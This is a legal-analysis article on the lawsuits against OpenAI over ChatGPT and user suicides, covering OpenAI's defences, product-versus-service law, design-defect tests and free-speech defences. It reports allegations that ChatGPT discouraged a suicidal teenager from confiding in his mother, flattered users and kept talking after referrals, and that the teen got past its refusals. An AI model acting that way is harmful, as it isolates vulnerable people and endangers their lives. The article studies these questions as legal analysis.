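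The complaint also includes a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, before ChatGPT existed. His parents' lawyers discuss only ChatGPT's reply, not what the message might mean for the cause of his death.

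## OpenAI's defence

In an answer filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 25 November 2025, OpenAI's lawyers argued that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death and that he had been at risk of suicide for years before he used it. OpenAI had not yet responded to the seven suits filed earlier that month, NBC News reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

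OpenAI's answer is still the fullest public account of its defence. No demurrer or other merits brief from OpenAI appears to be public in the coordinated proceeding. The company's other arguments are known from news reports and its filings in related cases.

### The answer in the Raine case

Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, a machine-written summary, reports that OpenAI and Altman answered the complaint with a general denial, which disputes every allegation at once. It also lists lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230 among their defences. Lawyers tend to include any defence they might later need, so the list gives little idea of which ones OpenAI will argue at trial.

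OpenAI's main factual claim is that a full reading of Adam's chats shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", though the company called it "a tragedy", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In a public statement on the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the Raines' original complaint had used selective portions of the chats and that its response supplied the missing context, including "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances".

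OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or people he trusted more than 100 times, a figure reported by both MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) and Claims Journal. TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* adds that the count covers about nine months of use. The Raines say Adam became a regular user in September 2024, about seven months before he died, so OpenAI may be counting from an earlier first use. Nobody outside the case can check the figure without the full transcripts.

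Even if OpenAI's count of referrals is right, it addresses only part of the Raines' complaint, because they object that ChatGPT carried on after giving Adam crisis resources. If ChatGPT made 100 referrals, each in response to a different one of the 377 messages that the Raines say moderation software flagged, about three-quarters of the flagged messages still drew no referral. Frequent referrals in Adam's last weeks would help OpenAI much more than a run of them in January that tailed off by April, but the published accounts of OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit don't give dates.

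The claim about Adam's earlier risk is easier to check. OpenAI said he told ChatGPT that, for several years before he used it, he had shown "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", including recurring suicidal thoughts. The Raines' own complaint contains a similar message. This history makes it hard to argue that ChatGPT gave Adam the idea of suicide, but it is a weaker reply to the allegation that ChatGPT made him more likely to act on it. A jury would have to decide that question of causation.

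OpenAI also told the court that in the weeks before his death Adam wrote that he had made repeated "cries for help" to people around him, including some he trusted, and that they had ignored him. The Raines allege that during the same weeks ChatGPT advised him against confiding in his mother. Both accounts could be true. Adam's messages are good evidence of how alone he felt, but much weaker evidence of what his family noticed or did.

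OpenAI may also use that passage to argue comparative fault. In California, a jury can divide responsibility for a harm among the people who contributed to it, and the defendant then pays less. OpenAI could accept some blame and argue that others bear most of it, without having to persuade jurors that ChatGPT was harmless. That argument could alienate jurors, because it would blame, among others, a dead teenager and perhaps his parents.

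OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, saying it wanted to limit how much sensitive material became public. On 17 December 2025 it added a note to its statement saying that the Raines had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision about the rest. So the Raines, whom OpenAI accused of quoting selectively, were willing to let the public read more. Their lawyers presumably do not expect the longer record to ruin their case, although OpenAI plainly expects it to help its own.

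### The terms of use

OpenAI's second defence in its answer is that Adam broke its rules. The company said that, to the extent that anything "caused" his death, it pointed to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*.

OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass protective measures, which OpenAI says Adam did. Its usage policies also prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* describes the age rule as a complete ban on users under 18. Particle.news describes it as a consent requirement, which fits better with OpenAI's decision to offer parental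 controls for teenagers' accounts.

According to TechCrunch, OpenAI also pointed to a help page that tells users not to rely on ChatGPT's output without checking it. That warning is about accuracy, but the Raines' failure-to-warn claim is mainly about psychological dependence, which the page does not cover.

Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to behave. This is a good answer to the self-harm rule. OpenAI instructed the model in its Model Spec not to quit conversations about mental health, so the company expected people to bring up suicide and had planned for it, which makes it hard to call such a conversation misuse. The rule on safeguards is more useful to OpenAI, because a user who deliberately gets round a refusal has done something the company tried to prevent. The Raines respond that OpenAI should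 have built a refusal that a 16-year-old could not get round.

The word "unforeseeable" in OpenAI's answer matters legally because, under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to strict liability only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had written a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm and ran software to detect such use, which is fairly strong evidence that it foresaw this misuse. The defence may therefore be more likely to reduce the damages OpenAI owes than to eliminate them.

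The argument also fits some of the other suits badly. The age rule does not apply to adults such as Zane Shamblin or Joe Ceccanti. Allan Brooks, who alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions, may not have broken any of the three rules. According to The San Francisco Focal, the complaint in the Habib case alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT directly whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The newspaper does not mention any attempt to bypass a safeguard. Mathias's father said the family knew about ChatGPT and had not worried about it, which could complicate an argument that his son used it without consent.

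OpenAI has also tried to use its terms to limit its liability. Asianet Newsable reports that the company cited its limitation-of-liability clause and a term under which people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk". A court would first have to decide whether the user had agreed to those terms. In KQED's coverage of a suit against xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, internet law expert Goldman said the answer often depends on how the screen looked when the user clicked through. Goldman also said courts are inconsistent about whether later updates bind users.

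Two California statutes could make the clause harder to enforce. The Family Code generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and lets their heirs do so if they die, which could matter to the Raines, Cedric Lacey and the Habibs. The Civil Code bars contracts that excuse a party from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. The Raines could try to use that provision too, because they have accused OpenAI of intentional misconduct since October 2025.

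There appears to be no report of OpenAI asking a court to send any of the coordinated cases to arbitration, a private procedure without a jury, although its terms for US consumers provide for it. The company answered the Raines' lawsuit in court and then supported coordination before a single judge. A defendant that litigates for long enough can lose its right to arbitrate, so a request would become harder to win as the cases went on.

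### Arguments in the coordinated proceeding

OpenAI has had little opportunity to argue the law in San Francisco. Murphy's stay delayed any challenge to the complaints, and in July the trial judge was only beginning to plan the litigation, Swift reported. In the meantime, OpenAI asked the public to wait. Its 27 February statement, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), says that these cases involve "many factors and circumstances that are often not reflected in the initial filings". OpenAI had made this argument in its Raine answer, and the statement extends it to every plaintiff.

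The San Francisco Focal appears to be the only public source for OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, and it did not quote the court filings or name the cases. If the argument succeeded, it would narrow the cases but not end them, because the families would still have their negligence claims.

OpenAI made its clearest public argument about duty in a different lawsuit, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

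In San Francisco, that argument would work best in the First County Bank case, where the victim was also someone other than the user. It would be harder to make against the Raines, because their son Adam was OpenAI's own customer and they allege that he told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts. OpenAI could still argue that it did not know what Adam wrote in the way a doctor knows what a patient says, because software processed his messages and no employee read them. The Raines' evidence about moderation scores matters partly because it might rebut this argument.

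Alongside the misuse defence, OpenAI could reasonably make the closely related argument that the user's own act caused the death. Unlike the misuse defence, this argument does not depend on the user having broken any rules, so it would apply equally to an adult who had followed them all. Courts have sometimes treated suicide as a superseding cause, meaning a later decision that breaks the legal link to the defendant. In the published excerpts of its Raine answer, OpenAI denies causation and blames Adam's use of ChatGPT, but does not use that term.

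OpenAI could also raise two defences from speech law, Section 230 and the First Amendment. Particle.news lists Section 230 in OpenAI's answer to the Raine suit, though OpenAI would have to explain why replies written by its own model count as content provided by others. In May 2026, National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* still treated both as defences that AI companies may raise. No public report appears to quote a First Amendment argument by OpenAI in these cases.

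Outside groups have made that argument more fully. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), an advocacy paper from a technology policy think tank, argues against liability for a chatbot's words but urges AI companies to take such deaths extremely seriously. It also acknowledges an early defeat, when a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against Character.AI on First Amendment grounds. The case later settled.

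OpenAI has also contested which court should hear the claims. In the federal suit over the Soelberg deaths, it argued that the judge should leave the dispute to the state courts because the cases were "substantially similar", according to MLex. Judge Seeborg rejected this argument in April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* quotes him as writing that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" on when a federal court must defer to a state one. He also found important differences between the cases. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and a company might know that its chatbot could contribute to self-harm but not that it could contribute to violence against others.

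OpenAI lost the motion because of this reasoning, but it could help the company in San Francisco. If knowledge of one danger does not prove knowledge of another, each group of plaintiffs may need its own evidence. Internal warnings about suicidal users would not necessarily help a plaintiff who developed delusions or the parents of a student who died of an accidental overdose.

### The benefits to other users

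OpenAI regularly compares these cases with the much larger number of people who use ChatGPT without harm. Its February statement begins by citing the more than 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week, for example to learn new skills or navigate complex healthcare systems. The company says it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm sensitive conversations and guide people towards real-world support. To do this, ChatGPT has to keep talking to people who say they are in trouble.

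The wider argument is that liability would discourage OpenAI from letting ChatGPT talk to people in distress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ChatGPT talks to 10,000 such people, 1,000 of them feel better or seek help as a result, and one comes to serious harm. If the company must pay for the one and earns nothing for the 1,000, its cheapest policy is to refuse all such conversations. Some of the 1,000 might then talk to a friend or a doctor, but others would have nobody to talk to late at night. OpenAI does not appear to have made this argument in a court filing, although it follows naturally from the company's public statements.

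Judges raised a similar concern about books in a decision in favour of the publisher G.P. Putnam's Sons. Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* quotes their fear that the threat of liability "could seriously inhibit those who wish to share thoughts and theories". They asked whether anyone would still write about cutting trees or keeping bees. Eugene Volokh, a senior fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, doubts that an author should be liable because a tiny fraction of the audience comes to harm. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, he gives the example of *Romeo and Juliet*, which portrays teenage suicide romantically.

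The comparison with books is weaker for the conversations in these suits, because ChatGPT responds to one person at a time, whereas an author writes the same words for every reader and cannot know that one of them is suicidal. The Raines allege that their son had told ChatGPT about his suicide attempts and plans. It could have changed its replies to him without changing what it told anyone else.

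The families' claims also would not make OpenAI liable for every bad outcome. A company that had taken reasonable care would not be liable in negligence merely because a user died. California's design defect law also lets a manufacturer defend a design by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI could use this defence, but it would need evidence about the people ChatGPT helps. The February statement gives a total number of users but doesn't estimate how many people in distress found ChatGPT useful or how many it made worse.

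The argument is much stronger against automatically ending conversations, as the Raines want, than against the message that the clinicians proposed in their open letter, because ChatGPT could give that message and continue the conversation.

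## Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

California's rule of strict product liability comes from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a power tool his wife had given him when a piece of wood flew out of it and hit him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to complain under the warranty, but the California Supreme Court held that he did not need the warranty. A manufacturer that puts an article on the market, knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, is liable if a defect injures someone.

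Justice Roger Traynor, who wrote the opinion, wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries because the people hurt were "powerless to protect themselves". In a separate opinion in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, he had also argued that a manufacturer can foresee dangers that a buyer cannot, and can insure against them and spread the cost over all its customers. Morgan Mitruka's article on California law, *The platform is the product* (SCOCAblog), adds that mass production had separated buyers from makers, so an injured person often had no contract with the manufacturer and little hope of finding out what had gone wrong in the factory.

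Courts did not extend strict liability to services, because a customer usually deals with the provider directly and can more easily show what a careful provider would have done. For example, a patient hurt by a defective scalpel can recover from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, but a patient hurt by a surgeon must prove that the surgeon was careless.

The families' strict liability claims over ChatGPT's design and missing warnings fail if ChatGPT is a service. If it is a product, a family could win a design claim even if OpenAI had tested GPT-4o as carefully as anyone could expect. The answer matters even more in the First County Bank case because the victim, Suzanne Adams, was not the user. California has applied strict liability to injured bystanders since 1969, but in a negligence claim OpenAI can argue that it owed her no duty.

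### Two tests for a defective design

Even if ChatGPT is a product, the families must show it was defective. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a worker hurt while operating a loader, the California Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff can use either or both.

Under the consumer expectations test, the plaintiff must prove that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used or misused in a foreseeable way. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. The court later limited the test, in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that people have no settled expectations about how a chatbot should answer someone who is suicidal. The families could reply that everyone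 expects a homework tool not to encourage a teenager's suicide. A 2026 decision about Tesla, quoted by SCOCAblog, may give them some help, because a California appeals court focused on consumers' "commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions", which are easier to prove than detailed expectations.

Under the risk-benefit test, jurors weigh the dangers of a design against its benefits. They consider how serious and likely the harm was and whether a safer design was feasible. They also consider what the safer design would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had. The plaintiff has to prove only that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that its contribution was more than remote or trivial. The manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The *Barker* court put this burden on manufacturers because they have most of the technical evidence.

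If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses. OpenAI would therefore lose under the risk-benefit test, where it has the burden, but would win under the consumer expectations test or on a negligence claim, where the family has it.

Strict liability for failure to warn is closer to negligence. A family must prove that the risk was known, or that scientists could have identified it at the time. They must also prove that ordinary users would not have recognised the danger and that the lack of a warning contributed to the harm.

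### The argument that ChatGPT is a service

The most detailed public version of the argument is in a 2023 decision by Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court in California's coordinated social media cases. The plaintiffs, minors and their parents, said the designs of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted young users and damaged their health. Kuhl concluded that the platforms were not products.

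Kuhl began with the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, which defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, can count if people buy and use them in much the same way as physical goods. Services do not count. She thought social media was too unlike physical goods, because the companies deal directly with their users and their algorithms adapt the experience to each person.

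Both points apply to ChatGPT at least as strongly. Users have a direct relationship with OpenAI because they open accounts and accept its terms, and Adam Raine had a paid subscription. OpenAI's reliance on those terms in its defence underlines that relationship. ChatGPT also adapts to each person by writing a new reply to every message, whereas social media companies mostly choose which existing posts to show someone.

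Kuhl also doubted that a jury could apply the *Barker* tests to something without a settled purpose. Everyone expects a lawnmower to cut grass, but a grandmother may use social media to see family photographs while a business uses it to find customers. People use ChatGPT in even more ways, from checking geometry to talking about a bereavement. This argument is weaker than it appears, because Greenman's Shopsmith had three functions and jurors only had to consider the one he was using. A jury could similarly decide what people expect from a chatbot when a user mentions suicide, without deciding what a programmer expects from it.

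Kuhl's remaining reason was that negligence law, which examines what a company did, better suited the plaintiffs' accusation. They alleged that the social media companies had meant to keep children online and knew it could hurt them, whereas courts developed strict liability partly to deal with defects that a manufacturer had not noticed. Using product law, she wrote, would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". This is a problem for the Raines because they also allege intentional misconduct, which makes their suit look more like the ones Kuhl thought belonged in negligence.

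OpenAI can also cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which federal appeals judges worried about discouraging authors. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. The judges held that a book's paper and binding are a product but the ideas in it are not, so strict liability did not apply to the encyclopedia's advice.

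OpenAI could say that the families likewise object to what ChatGPT told people. When the Raines quote its message telling Adam that he did not owe his parents survival, they object to what the message means. A character in a novel could say the same without making the novel a defective product. This is probably the company's best argument on this question, at least where a family relies on particular messages.

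The *Winter* judges made an exception for pilots' navigation charts, which they compared to a compass. They added that software might be similar if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". Kuhl gave that remark little weight because *Winter* did not involve software.

### The argument that ChatGPT is a product

Mitruka argues in SCOCAblog that a product is separate from what people do with it. A hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. Two people see different posts on Instagram, but the company gives both the same recommendation system and notifications. No employee tailors the feed to each user the way a lawyer tailors advice to a client.

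The article is about social media, but this part of the argument fits ChatGPT well. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, released it to hundreds of millions of people and kept control of it. When an update made the model too flattering in April 2025, the company withdrew the update. That was more like a product recall than a correction by someone providing a personal service. (OpenAI's own choice of words would not settle the question. Kuhl gave no weight to the social media companies' habit of calling their platforms "products".)

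Mitruka's claim that social media companies have no direct relationship with their billions of users fits OpenAI less well, and a judge may find it hard to accept. Mitruka also argues that companies should bear the cost of these injuries because they are best placed to prevent them and to insure against them. Kuhl objected that if such reasons were enough, nearly every injury claim would become a product claim.

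California appeals courts have applied strict liability to a navigation chart that left out the highest land near an airport (*Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen*, 1985) and to electricity, after a 7,000-volt surge entered a woman's home (*Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric*, 1985). The plaintiffs therefore do not have to show that ChatGPT is a physical object, and the chart case is an example of liability for wrong information. Kuhl distinguished the chart case because every pilot received the same defective chart, whereas each social media user has a different experience.

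The nearest California precedent on software is *Hardin v. PDX* (2014). A woman went blind after taking a drug, and a pharmacy's software had cut the most serious warning from her leaflet. She argued that the defective product was the program, not the information it printed. The appeals court let her claim continue because the software company had not shown that this theory must fail. It did not decide whether software is a product. The families could likewise argue that the defective product is ChatGPT, not the text it generates. Kuhl thought *Hardin* involved a simpler program that worked the same way for everyone.

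The families have a strong argument about design choices that a court can assess without judging any message, such as turning memory on by default and omitting age checks and alerts to parents. For example, a jury could decide whether OpenAI should have added age checks without reading any conversations.

Sycophancy is harder to classify because it exists only in what the model writes. The families' best argument is that sycophancy is a general tendency that engineers can measure over thousands of test conversations. One harmful reply would then be evidence of the tendency, much as one crash can be evidence of bad brakes. OpenAI could respond that training a model to be supportive is a choice about what it should write, which courts should treat like the ideas in a book. Neither argument is clearly right, and a judge might allow the claims about memory and age checks but reject those about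 sycophancy.

The judges in the chart case noted that the chart had failed to meet its maker's own design standards. The families could also argue that ChatGPT failed in the same way, because OpenAI's rules barred it from encouraging self-harm. However, the Raines also claim that ChatGPT's last messages to Adam followed OpenAI's rules closely. They can argue both in the alternative, but they may find it hard to persuade a jury of both.

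### How courts have ruled

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking with characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

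That headline overstates what Judge Anne Conway decided in May 2025. She treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia could sue over features such as the lack of age checks, but a harmful remark by a character would not be enough by itself. Conway's separate ruling on free speech was also preliminary. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project stressed that the founders had to stay in the case because of their personal involvement with the app. This may interest the families suing Sam Altman, although the ruling concerned the court's jurisdiction, not the founders' liability.

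Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. If Schulman adopted Conway's distinction, the Raines could probably keep their design claim about ChatGPT's memory and missing safeguards, but they would have more trouble with a claim based on particular sentences it wrote.

According to SCOCAblog, courts applying California law to other apps have disagreed about whether they are products or services. In *Neville v. Snap*, families said that Snapchat's design had helped dealers sell fentanyl to minors who then died. The judge, from the same Los Angeles court as Kuhl, called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to dismiss the product claims at that stage. Another state judge found Facebook more like a service. Two state judges said the same of Uber, but a federal judge treated Uber's app as a product.

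The federal judge handling a separate group of social media cases took an approach closer to Conway's. She considered features one at a time and held that some, such as parental controls and limits on session length, could be products. This approach would suit the ChatGPT cases, because the families object to several very different features. It would also slow the litigation, since the two sides would have to argue about each feature.

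### The social media trial

The California social media cases continued after Kuhl's decision on products. She dismissed all four product claims, including two that the plaintiffs had labelled as negligence, but she allowed a general negligence claim against every company. She also allowed a claim that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had fraudulently concealed risks. The claims she dismissed included one for negligence per se, as she recounts in a later decision, *Ruling on Defendants' Demurrer to Claims for Sex/Age Discrimination*. Four of the ChatGPT suits over deaths include negligence per se claims, though they cite different statutes.

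The first bellwether trial in the social media cases ended on 25 March 2026. A 20-year-old woman, called K.G.M. in court papers, had sued Meta and Google's YouTube. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) says she used social media compulsively as a small child and later suffered from depression and anxiety. The trial took almost seven weeks, and the jury reached its verdict on the ninth day of deliberations, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict*.

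The jury found both companies liable for negligence and failure to warn. It voted 10 to 2 for the plaintiff on every question, Good Morning America reported. The jurors did not consider whether the platforms were defective products, because Kuhl had already dismissed those claims.

| Damages | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
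| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and the compensatory figures follow that split. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) gives the punitive sums. Plaintiffs can therefore win punitive damages in California without proving that an app is a product. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). It may still be overturned, because Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

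### What binds Judge Schulman

Schulman must follow the California Supreme Court and the published decisions of the state's appeals courts. He does not have to follow other trial judges. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a San Diego County Superior Court judge quoted the rule that a written trial court ruling "has no precedential value". Federal judges' views on California law may persuade him but do not bind him, and a jury's verdict sets no precedent.

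| Decision | Court | What it decided | Binding on Schulman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Greenman*, *Barker* | California Supreme Court | The strict liability rule and the design tests | Yes, but neither case involved software |
| *Fluor*, *Pierce* | California Court of Appeal | Charts and electricity can be products | Yes, on those points |
| *Hardin* | California Court of Appeal | A claim over software could continue | Yes, but it left the product question open |
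| *Winter* | Federal appeals court | Ideas in a book are not a product | No |
| *Garcia* | Federal trial court in Florida | A chatbot app can be a product as to defects in the app | No |
| Social media cases, 2023 | Los Angeles Superior Court | Social media platforms are not products | No |
| *Neville* | Los Angeles Superior Court | Product claims over Snapchat could continue | No |
| Los Angeles verdict, 2026 | Trial jury | Meta and YouTube were negligent | No |

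No binding decision settles whether a chatbot is a product, so Schulman has considerable freedom. Kuhl's ruling will probably influence him because she considered the California cases in detail, but he could reasonably decide differently about ChatGPT. A published appeals decision on the social media verdict would bind him, though it may not discuss products, since the jury decided only negligence claims.

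Schulman may not have ruled on the question yet. On 1 December 2026, KQED wrote that the families were still "learning whether the law can hold" OpenAI responsible. Schulman also has to decide when to rule. Kuhl treated the question as one of law, which a judge can answer before hearing any evidence. The *Neville* judge thought it was too early to answer at the demurrer stage. If Schulman agrees with the *Neville* judge, the families could obtain OpenAI's internal records on GPT-4o's design before he decides.

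### How a family would prove its case

An invented example shows the difference between strict liability and negligence. Leo, a 19-year-old student, has used ChatGPT for coursework for eight months. One evening he writes that he has been thinking about suicide and that his sister has offered to come over. ChatGPT replies warmly and gives him the number of a crisis line. It then tells him he does not have to see his sister if he isn't ready, and offers to keep talking. The conversation lasts two more hours. Leo dies the next day, and his parents sue.

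For a strict liability claim over the design, Leo's parents must first persuade the judge that ChatGPT is a product. They would be wise to object to a general tendency to draw users away from other people, because objecting to one sentence about his sister looks more like objecting to speech. They must then prove that this tendency was a substantial factor in his death, perhaps with evidence that he would otherwise have let his sister visit.

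The parents must also satisfy one of the two *Barker* tests. Under the consumer expectations test, they would have to prove that ordinary users do not expect a chatbot to discourage a suicidal person from seeing family. Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI would have to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The parents could argue that ChatGPT should have given the same warm reply but encouraged Leo to see his sister, and OpenAI would struggle to name a benefit that would be lost. OpenAI would have a better answer if the parents argued that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation. Under either test, the parents could win without proving that anyone at OpenAI knew of the problem.

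To win a negligence claim, the plaintiffs would have to prove that OpenAI owed a duty of care, that it acted less carefully than a reasonable company would have given what it knew or should have known, and that this caused the deaths.

If OpenAI had run 10,000 realistic test conversations about suicide before releasing the model, and the model had never discouraged anyone from seeing family, the parents would probably lose in negligence. They could still win under the consumer expectations test, although such a rare failure would help OpenAI prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. If the model had instead discouraged users from seeing family in 200 of the tests and OpenAI had released it unchanged, the parents would have a good case on either claim. They might also have grounds for punitive damages.

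On either claim, the parents would have to prove what caused Leo's death, and comparative fault could reduce their damages. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would therefore not help a family whose main difficulty is proving causation.

If Schulman ruled that ChatGPT is a service, the parents could no longer use the consumer expectations test or the rule that makes OpenAI justify its design. They could still sue for negligence and base their wrongful death and survival claims on it. The Los Angeles verdict suggests that such a case can succeed, though K.G.M. was alive to testify about what happened to her.

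The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* labels one negligence claim "design defect" and another "failure to warn", and it has no general negligence claim. Kuhl dismissed the two similar claims in the social media cases because the plaintiffs had based them on product law. If Schulman did the same, the Raines could lose their negligence claims along with their strict liability claims. He could avoid that by reading the claims as ordinary negligence or by letting the family rewrite them, which California judges usually allow when rewriting would fix the problem. The social media plaintiffs rewrote their failure-to-warn claim without relying on product law, and K.G.M. won partly on failure to warn.

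## Are the chatbot's replies protected speech?

OpenAI could defeat some of the families' claims with two federal laws, whether Schulman treats ChatGPT as a product or a service. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, and it overrides state law, including California's rules on negligence and defective products. Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields online services from liability for content provided by others.

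OpenAI would have to describe ChatGPT in nearly opposite ways to use both the First Amendment and Section 230 as defenses. It would argue under the First Amendment that the replies are expression, either OpenAI's own or something users have a right to read, and under Section 230 that the replies came from other people. A defendant may plead both, but a judge who accepted one account would probably doubt the other.

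### The song cases

Damages can burden speech even without an official ban, because a court enforces the award and other speakers notice it. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1964 that fear of damages may inhibit people more than fear of prosecution. Audiences also lose if publishers withhold material that nearly everyone could have read safely. An essay from the Free Speech Center cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers and suggests that such suits may restrict AI users more than any legislation.

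The main California precedent is *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), decided by the state Court of Appeal. John McCollum, a 19-year-old with alcohol and emotional problems, died by suicide in 1984 after a night of listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. His family sued Osbourne and his record company, alleging that the song "Suicide Solution" presented suicide as the only way out. One of their claims relied on the same aiding-suicide statute that four families now cite against OpenAI.

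The judges applied the incitement test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Under that test, a state can punish someone for advocating a crime only if the speaker means to bring about imminent lawless action and the words are likely to do so. The McCollums therefore had to show that Osbourne intended his music to make listeners kill themselves at once, and that it was likely to have that effect. The judges found neither, reasoning that no lyric told anyone to do anything concrete at a particular time and that reasonable people do not take lyrics literally. The family lost on a demurrer, before either side presented evidence.

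Negligence was not enough in an earlier case either. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), the plaintiff's attackers had recently seen a similar assault in a television film. Her lawyer said in his opening statement that he would prove negligence and recklessness but could not prove incitement, and the trial judge then dismissed the case. The California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal. The Volokh Conspiracy lists similar decisions from other states, including suits over children who were injured or died copying television stunts.

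Character.AI relied on the Osbourne litigation when Megan Garcia sued it over her son's death. Its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference," according to Courthouse News. OpenAI could make the same argument in San Francisco, and it would have an advantage there because *McCollum* binds Judge Schulman where it applies.

The families have good grounds to argue that the McCollum ruling does not apply, because ChatGPT, unlike a recording artist, was answering one person. The McCollums alleged that Osbourne had a "special relationship" with his fans, partly because he sang to "you", but he did not know John McCollum existed. ChatGPT also replied in plain prose, so a reader had no reason to take its advice as a poetic device.

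If the incitement test applies, the families will probably fail it. Zane Shamblin's final exchange meets the imminence requirement far better than any song, but the test also requires intent, and nobody alleges that OpenAI wanted its customers to die. The families therefore need a way to avoid the test.

### Whether a model's output is speech

One argument is that a chatbot's replies are not speech at all. Matthew Bergman, who represents several of the families, told Bloomberg Law that generative AI is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and does not communicate anyone's thoughts. A technology law clinic at the University of Colorado similarly argued, in a brief supporting Garcia, that a model has no intent or expressive purpose. The clinic compared speech law with copyright law, which does not protect works that no human created.

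The lawyers also have some support from the US Supreme Court. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most of the justices thought that a social media company expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but wrote in a separate opinion, which does not bind other courts, that the answer might differ if an algorithm made the choices without human direction.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the families' case. Bergman said that developers set rough parameters and then the chatbot is "on its own". But the Raines allege that people at OpenAI wrote rules for how ChatGPT should discuss suicide, and that its last messages to Adam followed those rules. If so, people at OpenAI decided, at least in general terms, what ChatGPT should express. OpenAI could cite that allegation to argue that the replies carry a human message.

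Character.AI's lawyers made a different argument for protection, that people have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. This argument does not depend on the model having anything to express. Garcia replied that listeners' rights derive from a human speaker, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

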